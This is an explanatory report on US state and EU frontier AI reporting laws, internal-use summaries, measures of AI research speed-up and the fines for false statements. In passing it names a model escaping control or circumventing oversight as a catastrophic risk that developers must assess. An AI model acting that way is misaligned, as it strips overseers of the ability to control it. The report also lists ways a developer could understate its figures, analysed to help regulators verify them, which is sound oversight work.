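# Certification and penalties for accurate reporting by AI developers

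## What AI developers must report to governments

Frontier AI reporting laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to disclose how they assess and manage severe risks from those models. The companies must disclose some of this information publicly and some confidentially to a government office. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that follow it closely, in many places word for word. The European Union has its own rules for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025.

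All of these laws depend on companies describing themselves accurately. Outsiders can at least run their own tests on a model that is on sale. A model that only the developer's staff can use is much harder for them to test, and developers now rely heavily on their own models for AI research. Perhaps the most important unknown here is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster a developer's AI research advances with its AI systems than it would without them. A value of 1 means that the systems make no difference, and a value of 3 means that the developer makes three years of progress in one year.

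In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why a government might want information about the automation of AI R&D. Better AI systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, which then do even more. If this loop overcomes obstacles such as scarce computing power and tasks that are hard to automate, years of progress could take months. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, but point out that much of the data needed to settle the question exists only inside AI companies.

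### Who has to file, where and from when

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, which have heavier duties, are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

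The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must report serious safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report these incidents and publish a shorter transparency report.

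These requirements cover little of what happens before release. SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house never triggers a transparency report. The law covers such models through a separate filing, the internal-use summary, which large frontier developers send to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

New York's counterpart is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers must also register by submitting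 a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact persons, and they share the office's running costs.

Illinois came third, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in the first week of July 2026. The Act generally takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but some duties, including the published framework and an annual independent audit, start a year later. The Act's wording sets no later date for the internal-use summary, so the summary appears to be due from 2027.

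Under the EU AI Act, companies send disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California has companies publish comparable ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no revenue test. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, but it is debatable how far they apply to models that never leave the company.

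| | Threshold for the fullest duties | Recipient | Incident deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Same | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
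| EU | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission (AI Office) | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by the beginning of December 2026, though the Trump administration has tried to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a March 2026 White House legislative framework and a July 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal, and notes that none is a statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

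The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would as introduced bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas make up nearly all of the three state laws. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would replace the bar with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full revised text was not yet out. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still move faster than Congress.

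A federal law could also affect state reporting requirements without overriding them. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that meets a federal standard the state has designated as equivalent counts as complying with the entire Act. California and New York offer a similar route only for incident reporting. A modest federal reporting law could therefore replace the internal-use summary required in Illinois, but not those required in California and New York, provided that it also required independent audits, as Illinois requires of an equivalent standard.

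### The path of an internal-use summary

Suppose a large frontier developer's researchers have used a new model for several months to write code and run experiments. The company's published framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from that kind of use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company chooses the tests and thresholds. Its staff carry out the assessment, which might run to hundreds of pages of test results, usage logs, interviews with engineers and internal disagreement about what the evidence means.

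SB 53 requires the company to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment", but it does not specify who writes the summary, set a form, length or minimum content, or require a signature. The wording presupposes that the company has made an assessment. The pressure to make one comes from the separate duty to follow its own framework. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. New York is stricter, since its office has to agree to the change.

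The company submits the summary through a confidential channel. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers one for both incident reports and the periodic internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know, and the summary is exempt from the California Public Records Act. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries.

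There are decent reasons for secrecy. A candid assessment could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, and a company that expected publication would probably write something blander. But secrecy also prevents outside readers from noticing if a summary seems inconsistent with the previous quarter's or with what the company tells its investors. State staff would have to check for this themselves, and the statute gives them little incentive to. Cal OES must review incident reports but has no such duty for the summaries. Its annual public report, which begins in January 2027, covers only incidents. CalMatters (2025) notes that incident reports, though closed to records requests, can still be shared with legislators and the governor. The clause that permits this sharing does not mention internal-use summaries.

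This also matters for enforcement, because only the Attorney General can sue over a false statement and the summary goes to a different agency. New York's RAISE Act addresses the problem by allowing the state's office to pass summaries to other government bodies and requiring it to consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate.

The company submits only a summary, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the assessment, test results or logs behind it. The law also doesn't require the company to keep them, because its five-year retention rule applies to material that a developer redacts from published documents, and the internal-use summary isn't published. The Attorney General could seek the evidence through discovery in a lawsuit, and the state's general investigative powers may cover some of it, since SB 53 leaves other law intact. Those routes are most useful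 to someone who already suspects that a summary is wrong. The European Commission is better placed because it can request documentation from a provider without first going to court.

### The missing figure

A company could follow all of these steps without mentioning how much AI has sped up its research. The California, New York and Illinois laws list what frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports must contain, down to the languages a model supports, but none of them includes a measure of how fast AI is accelerating research. The definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it either. A threefold speed-up is not in itself a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, so it belongs in a summary only if the developer's own assessment treats it as a cause of one of these.

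Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about current mandatory reporting in general. They find that the rules, including those in California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify indicators. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues find this coverage incomplete and uneven. Anthropic, for instance, says that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. That share does not measure how much AI sped up the work.

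One proposal is that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standardised indicators to governments and third-party auditors. Some indicators would help assess whether runaway acceleration is likely at all, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Others are meant to detect when acceleration begins, by tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. The rest concern oversight: how a company decides to widen internal use of its AI systems, where those systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, who monitors them, and what has gone wrong. The strongest requirements would apply to companies at the frontier of AI research capability or above some threshold of it.

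The author list gives the proposal some weight because it includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. However, the proposal's wording, "should consider", is far from a draft rule. The measures it lists also don't include the speed-up itself. A company can count contributions and track efficiency, but a speed-up compares its actual pace of research with the pace it would have managed without its AI systems, and nobody observes that second pace.

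The RAISE Act lets New York's office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the state could conceivably ask for such indicators by regulation. California would more likely need to amend its statute.

### From a report to an accurate report

California's general approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report argues that this suits a field where early rules may entrench the wrong practice and late ones may leave people exposed. It also accepts that California has to become better able to carry out evaluations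 and respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research.

Regulators trust what developers report about internal use, mostly without verification. An unsigned company summary that no outsider has checked against the records is about the weakest evidence a regulator can receive.

Certification and assurance could each strengthen a developer's report in a different way. Suppose a developer reports to the state that its research speed-up is 1.5. If the head of research signs a declaration that the figure is accurate, the declaration is a certification, whether or not she makes it under oath. It adds no new evidence, but it identifies someone who has to answer for the number. If an independent firm examines the company's records and states its own conclusion on whether the figure is accurate, that conclusion is assurance. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance,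 which rests on less testing. A report can have either certification or assurance without the other.

Four conditions must hold for any of this to produce accurate figures. The quantity needs a definition, because otherwise 1.5 and 3 may both be defensible readings of the same evidence, and neither is false. A particular person has to be responsible for the figure, or each contributor can believe that the error was somebody else's. There has to be a real chance of detecting errors, which requires access to the underlying records and someone with a reason to check them. Detection must also have a consequence serious enough that the company or the person would work to avoid it. A heavy penalty cannot make up for a missing definition, since a prosecutor would have nothing to prove false. California's internal-use summary already carries a civil penalty for materially false statements, but it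 lacks a defined quantity, a responsible person and a real chance of detection.

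## How internal research speed-up is measured and how it can be understated

A developer has to estimate its research speed-up from things it can count, such as lines of code, survey answers and test scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. It recommends using several together, because no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

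### How much of the work AI does

The share of code written by AI is probably the easiest figure to produce. A company divides the number of AI-written lines merged into its codebase by the total number of lines merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share written by Claude, its AI model, at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more. Both can be right, because the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only code merged to production.

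To check the share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote, an outsider would need the codebase and the attribution software, which Anthropic admits has gaps. The check would then be fairly mechanical, but an outsider would learn little from it about speed. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

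Anthropic's measure of the share of research led by AI covers more than coding. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were.

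The ratings run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. Anthropic reported that 26% of work in August was at AL4, or "leads", where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% was at the collaborative level (AL3) or above, and none was at AL5.

Outsiders can read the scale, but they can't see the tasks or repeat the ratings. The rater is also a version of the system whose work it rates. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed third-party evaluators to monitor metrics such as this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

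### How much faster people work

Developers can measure speed-up by asking their staff about it directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model they were using internally. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

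The answer depends heavily on how respondents understand the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several things that "4x" could mean:

- Having no AI but staff who do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, would be equally good for the company.
- Having no AI but four times as many staff would be equally good. This is a much weaker claim, since extra people are less useful than faster ones.
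- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker too, because without AI the staff would have chosen different work.

When the fourfold figure first appeared, Redwood Research complained that the public knew almost nothing about the survey, including how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic has since published more about the method, but outsiders would still need the individual responses to check the median. They could not tell from any document whether the respondents had assessed themselves accurately.

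In a randomized trial, researchers draw up a set of tasks, allow AI help on a random selection, forbid it on the rest, and compare how long the work takes or how good it is. Random assignment matters because people otherwise use AI where they expect it to help most. Chan and colleagues propose a version that compares people working with AI, people working alone, and AI working alone.

A trial can also show whether people judge their own speed correctly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic cites this finding as a reason to discount its own poll. People can also underestimate this help. Chan and colleagues point out that those used to AI tools may expect more from them and stop noticing the benefit.

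Trials are expensive because they need skilled participants and matched tasks. Their results also vary with the participants' expertise and the kind of task, so this year's trial may not be comparable with last year's. Outsiders can run trials on commercially available models, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them on models kept in-house.

### What models can do and how fast they improve

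METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, tests the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude models, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later, and Anthropic says it has been doubling roughly every four months.

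Outsiders can repeat these tests on any model they can use. The precise values have become less dependable as models reach the limit of METR's tasks, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes METR's Joel Becker as "increasingly nervous" about them. Even a perfect measurement would not show how much research has sped up, because test tasks leave out much of what slows real research, such as vague objectives and coordination between projects. Longer task lengths suggest that automation is getting closer, but they don't show how close it is.

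Analysts can measure the pace of progress by plotting benchmark scores over time and comparing the recent slope with an earlier one. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Epoch AI publishes the scores, so anyone can redo the calculation. But it notes that the change coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so progress could have accelerated without AI doing much of the research.

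Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking computing efficiency, which has the same weakness. A company can measure how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a given score, but better data or larger training runs may explain the reduction.

The best evidence so far on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the acceleration.

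The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If a team with this much access can't narrow the range further, it would be hard to contradict a developer that reported 1.3.

Outsiders can't redo the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

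### Anthropic's figures side by side

Someone who read only one of the following figures could come away with a very different impression of Anthropic from someone who read another.

| Figure | Date (2026) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| 26% | August | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| About 4x | March | Median employee's estimate of their own output, compared with no AI |
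| Under 2x | April | Effect of AI help on overall progress, in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview |
| At least 1.5x | September | Speed-up in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports it |
| About 2x | October | METR's estimate of the pace of capability gains, compared with a year earlier |

All of these can be true at once. A share of code or of tasks isn't a speed, and a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so. The standard way to show this is Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Anthropic also applies to itself. Suppose that AI accelerates a share *s* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

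S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The first term in the denominator is the time taken by the work that AI does not speed up, and the second is the time taken by the work that it does. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it was, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI makes only 50% of the work ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.55, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the second speed-up above 2, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. Anthropic has already met such a limit, as human review became a bottleneck when Claude wrote more code.

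The value of *s* depends on what counts as research. Writing code and running experiments surely count, but meetings, waiting for training runs and deciding what to work on may not. A company that includes them could arrive at 50% where a narrower definition gives 80%, and would then report half the speed-up without making any false entries.

A subtler mistake, taking *s* from current time logs, understates the speed-up even more. In the formula, *s* is the share of time that the accelerated work would take *without* AI. In the 80% example, that work now takes only 0.08 of the remaining 0.28, or about 29% of the working day. A company that used 0.29 for *s* would get a speed-up of about 1.35 instead of 3.6.

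Computing power also limits progress, so staff could do everything four times faster without doubling the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research estimates the effect of such a speed-up if computing power for experiments doesn't increase. It assumes that research progress grows with staff speed to the power of 0.55, which makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It also assumes that research on algorithms drives about two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs drive the rest. Overall progress would then be roughly 1.75 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third).

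That result depends on the exponent. The author finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. He also doubts the fourfold gain. His own low-confidence guess was that staff worked 1.55 times as fast, which under the same assumptions would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic estimated in its April system card that AI help would double overall progress only if the gain for staff were roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which implies a gain of about 40x. A Redwood Research analysis puts the requirement at about 5.3x. The disagreement may be entirely honest, but a government that received only the final figure could not tell how much it depended on the model used to convert staff gains into overall progress.

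METR's doubling figure is newer than the April estimate and measures something slightly different. It compares one year's pace with an earlier pace, not with the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI's extra help accounted for 60% of the rise, the pace without that help would have been 1.4. The extra help would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast (2 divided by 1.4), not twice as fast. However, the comparison leaves out the help AI already gave in the earlier period.

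### Routes to a lower figure

A developer that wanted to report a low speed-up would seldom need to falsify anything. It could choose among methods that are each defensible, and this becomes understatement when its own evidence supports a higher figure. The main routes are these:

- Definition. The same ratings from Anthropic's index show that AI works fully autonomously on none of the research, leads 26% of it, and collaborates on or leads more than 90%. A company could report any of the three. It could also report progress overall (1.75 in Redwood Research's example) when the question was about research (2.15).
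- Baseline. If AI made research 1.4 times faster last year and 2.1 times faster this year, a comparison with last year gives 1.5. The starting date matters too. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's measured acceleration is 1.86x if the new trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28x if it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6.
- Sampling. A company can survey teams that make little use of AI, or run trials on tasks that suit it badly. The choice of average also has an effect. If five researchers report gains of 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 4 and 8, the median is 1.3 and the mean is about 3.1.
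- Timing. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A summary based on data from a few months earlier could be accurate for its period and badly out of date on arrival. A company could also take its measurements just before staff begin using a stronger model.
- Omission. Leaving out unreleased models can hide part of an acceleration. Adding recent internal models to the public ones raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7x to about 1.9x, according to thezvi. A company can also report only a minimum, since "at least 1.5x" remains true if the best estimate is 3x.

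A broad definition of research, a recent baseline and slightly old data might each look reasonable on its own, but together they could reduce the reported speed-up from 3 to 1.3.

Fixing the method in advance would prevent many of these ways of understating the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on the US government's database of occupations. Companies that used the list would find it harder to redefine "research" to suit the result. A regulator could also require a developer to keep the same baseline, sample and dates from one summary to the next, and to report the figure under both the old and new methods if it changes any of them. This would make a sudden change of method visible, though it would not make the estimate correct.

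### Slow for regulators, fast for investors

A developer has reasons to give regulators a low figure for research speed-up. A high figure could invite closer supervision, such as the stricter requirements that Chan, Winter and colleagues propose for the leading companies. It could also trigger the developer's own commitments. Anthropic's policy sets its "dramatic acceleration" threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from her organisation's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a company that admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy may attract public or regulatory scrutiny.

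Companies have the opposite incentive with investors. A company whose AI triples its researchers' output looks likely to stay ahead of competitors, and can point to that gain to justify its spending on computing power. Claiming such a gain also helps with recruitment and sales. Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and warn that companies could leave out weak ones or report them selectively. The conflict was sharper when METR's assessment came out in early November, because Anthropic was planning to go public later that month in what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

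These incentives don't apply equally to every company. Anthropic has published figures that make its research look highly automated while its chief executive calls for the industry to slow down. A developer that wants regulation may prefer governments to see rapid acceleration, and might even overstate it, while one that is falling behind may prefer to disclose nothing.

When a company's incentives with investors and with the state conflict, comparing what it tells each is one of the few checks that doesn't require measuring the speed-up again. Suppose a company tells investors that AI has made its research three times faster, but tells the state 1.3 times. If AI makes the affected tasks ten times faster, Amdahl's law implies that those tasks make up about 74% of the work under the first figure and about 26% under the second. The regulator can then ask why the two figures for the same researchers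 differ so much.

The gap may have a good explanation. The investor figure might describe coding alone, or a later month, or what staff believe about their own output. The regulator therefore has reason to demand an explanation, but the gap doesn't prove that the report is false. The most useful explanation would be a reconciliation, in which the company starts from one figure and shows how each change of definition, baseline, sample and date leads to the other. If the steps don't add up, the regulator knows which records to request.

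A careful company could avoid the problem by telling investors only that AI has "transformed" its research, a claim too vague to compare with a reported number. It would be harder to obscure its use of computing power, which Chan and colleagues suggest reporting to governments in confidence. Suppose a developer reports a speed-up of 1.2 while it moves much of its computing power from experiments to AI agents that do research. It may be counting on better future models, or buying capacity early. But this is a large expense for a 20% gain, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the internal forecast that justified it.

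## What the frontier AI laws forbid and what a breach costs

California, New York and Illinois forbid AI developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, in almost identical words. The bans apply to statements made to anyone, including reporters and investors, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. They are weaker against a developer that understates how much its research has sped up, because that may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

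### What the bans cover

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about their management of that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they implement and comply with their published framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, contains the same prohibitions and exemption, as does the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage.

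None of the three texts defines "materially". Lawyers usually call a false statement material if it could influence the decision of the person who relies on it. A misspelt model name in an internal-use summary would not be material, but reporting a speed-up of 1.3 when the evidence supports 3 probably would be, if state staff use the figure to decide how closely to watch the developer.

It is less clear when a speed-up figure is "about catastrophic risk". Suppose a company writes in a summary that its model is unlikely to escape oversight because the model has made research only 1.3 times as fast. The ban very likely applies, because the figure supports a claim about risk. It probably doesn't apply to the same figure in a blog post about productivity. A cautious company could therefore publish its speed-up figures separately from any claims about risk.

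The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A research head who sincerely believes a careless estimate has acted in good faith, but the statement may still be unreasonable, and then the company has broken the law. The state can therefore win without proving that anyone knew the truth. None of the texts specifies which side has to prove good faith. Reasonableness is also harder to judge for an estimate than for a plain fact.

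The bans do not mention omissions. A half-truth can still mislead, as when a company reports only a minimum and its best estimate is much higher. But a company that leaves out the speed-up altogether has made no statement about it. The laws separately penalise failing to send a "compliant document", but this does little to prevent such an omission because the internal-use summary has no required contents.

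Before it was amended, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. The Attorney General would have needed evidence of what people at the company knew, such as emails, but could have acted against misleading omissions.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply. The Commission has to specify what it wants, so this works only if it knows what to ask for. It could, for example, ask for the provider's estimate of the research speed-up, the method behind it and any higher internal estimate. A provider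 that then left out the higher estimate would have given an incomplete answer.

| | The three state laws | RAISE as first passed | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework | Statements in or about required documents | Replies to a Commission request |
| Companies bound | All frontier developers; for the framework, only large ones | Large developers | Providers of general-purpose models |
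| State of mind | None specified | Knowledge | Intent or negligence |
| Omissions | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered, as incomplete information |
| Exception | Good faith and reasonable | None | None, though a careful error is not negligent |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission |

From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer's annual auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers both the ban on false statements and the internal-use summary. California and New York don't require anyone to look for false statements.

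### A ban without a fine

SB 53 binds smaller frontier developers to the first part of the ban, but its penalty section covers forbidden statements only by "a large frontier developer", so companies below the revenue threshold do not face the fine. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

The gap matters especially for the research speed-up. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model above the computing threshold, and keep it in-house to accelerate its own research. With almost no sales, it would owe California no internal-use summary and face no fine under SB 53 for a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if its research were accelerating faster than any other developer's.

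The ban still has some effect on such a company. SB 53 protects employees at developers of any size who work on safety-incident risk and report a violation. It also leaves other legal remedies in place, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. The Attorney General could argue that a breach of SB 53 is such a practice. The company would reply that the Legislature deliberately left small developers out of the penalty section, and it's hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

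Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, so a competitor, customer or watchdog group that spots a false statement can complain but can't bring its own case under these acts.

### The maximum fines

| | Maximum fine for a false statement | Fine for a missing or false disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | No such filing |
| New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | $1,000 a day |
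| Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | $1,000 a day |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No such filing |

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on the violation's severity. The codified text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) has the same figure. Some summaries give a maximum of $10 million for repeat violations, but the statute has no separate maximum for those. The $10 million figure probably comes from an earlier draft of the bill.

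The daily fines apply to the statement that large developers file in New York and Illinois to identify their owners and contact persons. The state agencies can impose these fines after a hearing, without going to court. The rule covers any "false information", with no materiality test or good-faith exception, and in this respect it is stricter than the main ban. However, $1,000 a day comes to only $365,000 a year, and the ownership details contain no information about research. Both states let their agencies require further information in the statement, so an agency might try to add a speed-up figure, though a developer would surely object that the filing is meant for registration.

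### How many violations?

None of the state laws defines a "violation", so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer reports a speed-up of 1.3 in four quarterly summaries when its own evidence supports 3, and suppose the ban covers that figure.

- If the court treats the four summaries as one continuing falsehood, the maximum is $1 million in any of the states.
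- If each summary is a violation, the maximum is $4 million in California. In New York or Illinois it is $10 million, made up of $1 million for the first summary and $3 million for each of the other three.
- If each summary contains five misleading statements and each of them counts, there are 20 violations. The maximum is then $20 million in California and $58 million in New York or Illinois.

The word "subsequent" is also ambiguous. It could mean any later violation, as in these sums, or only one that follows a court's finding of a first violation. On the second reading, fines for the four summaries would total at most $4 million in New York, the same as in California. A developer that sent the same summaries to all three states could be fined separately in each. Those fines could total $24 million if each summary counts as one violation and the higher tier applies to later ones.

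Small penalties can add up to very large totals when courts count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The trial court had counted brochures and other marketing communications separately. There would be far fewer violations to count in confidential summaries, since they go to one office about four times a year. A court would have more to count if a company repeated a false claim in interviews, system cards and investor presentations.

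### How the fines shrank

The original bills in both California and New York set fines ten times as high as those in the final laws. *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11, 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made to the California bill "to address opposition concerns". They reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

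Together, these changes mean that a company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer faces a fine. For a larger company, the maximum fine is a tenth of the original, there is a new defence, and there is no longer a requirement to give an auditor access. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the amended bill, while Anthropic supported it.

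New York reduced its maximum penalties after its legislature had passed the RAISE Act with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a text that mostly follows California's. The new maximums are $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

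In the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to write clearer duties and has little to do with the size of the fines. The lower fines look more like a result of matching California, although New York kept a higher maximum for repeat violations.

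Under the amendments, the Attorney General no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was false, which is often the hardest part of such a case. But the amended penalty section drops an express power to seek court orders against a developer, leaving only fines. The amendments also remove the duty to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, so evidence of a false statement may be harder to find.

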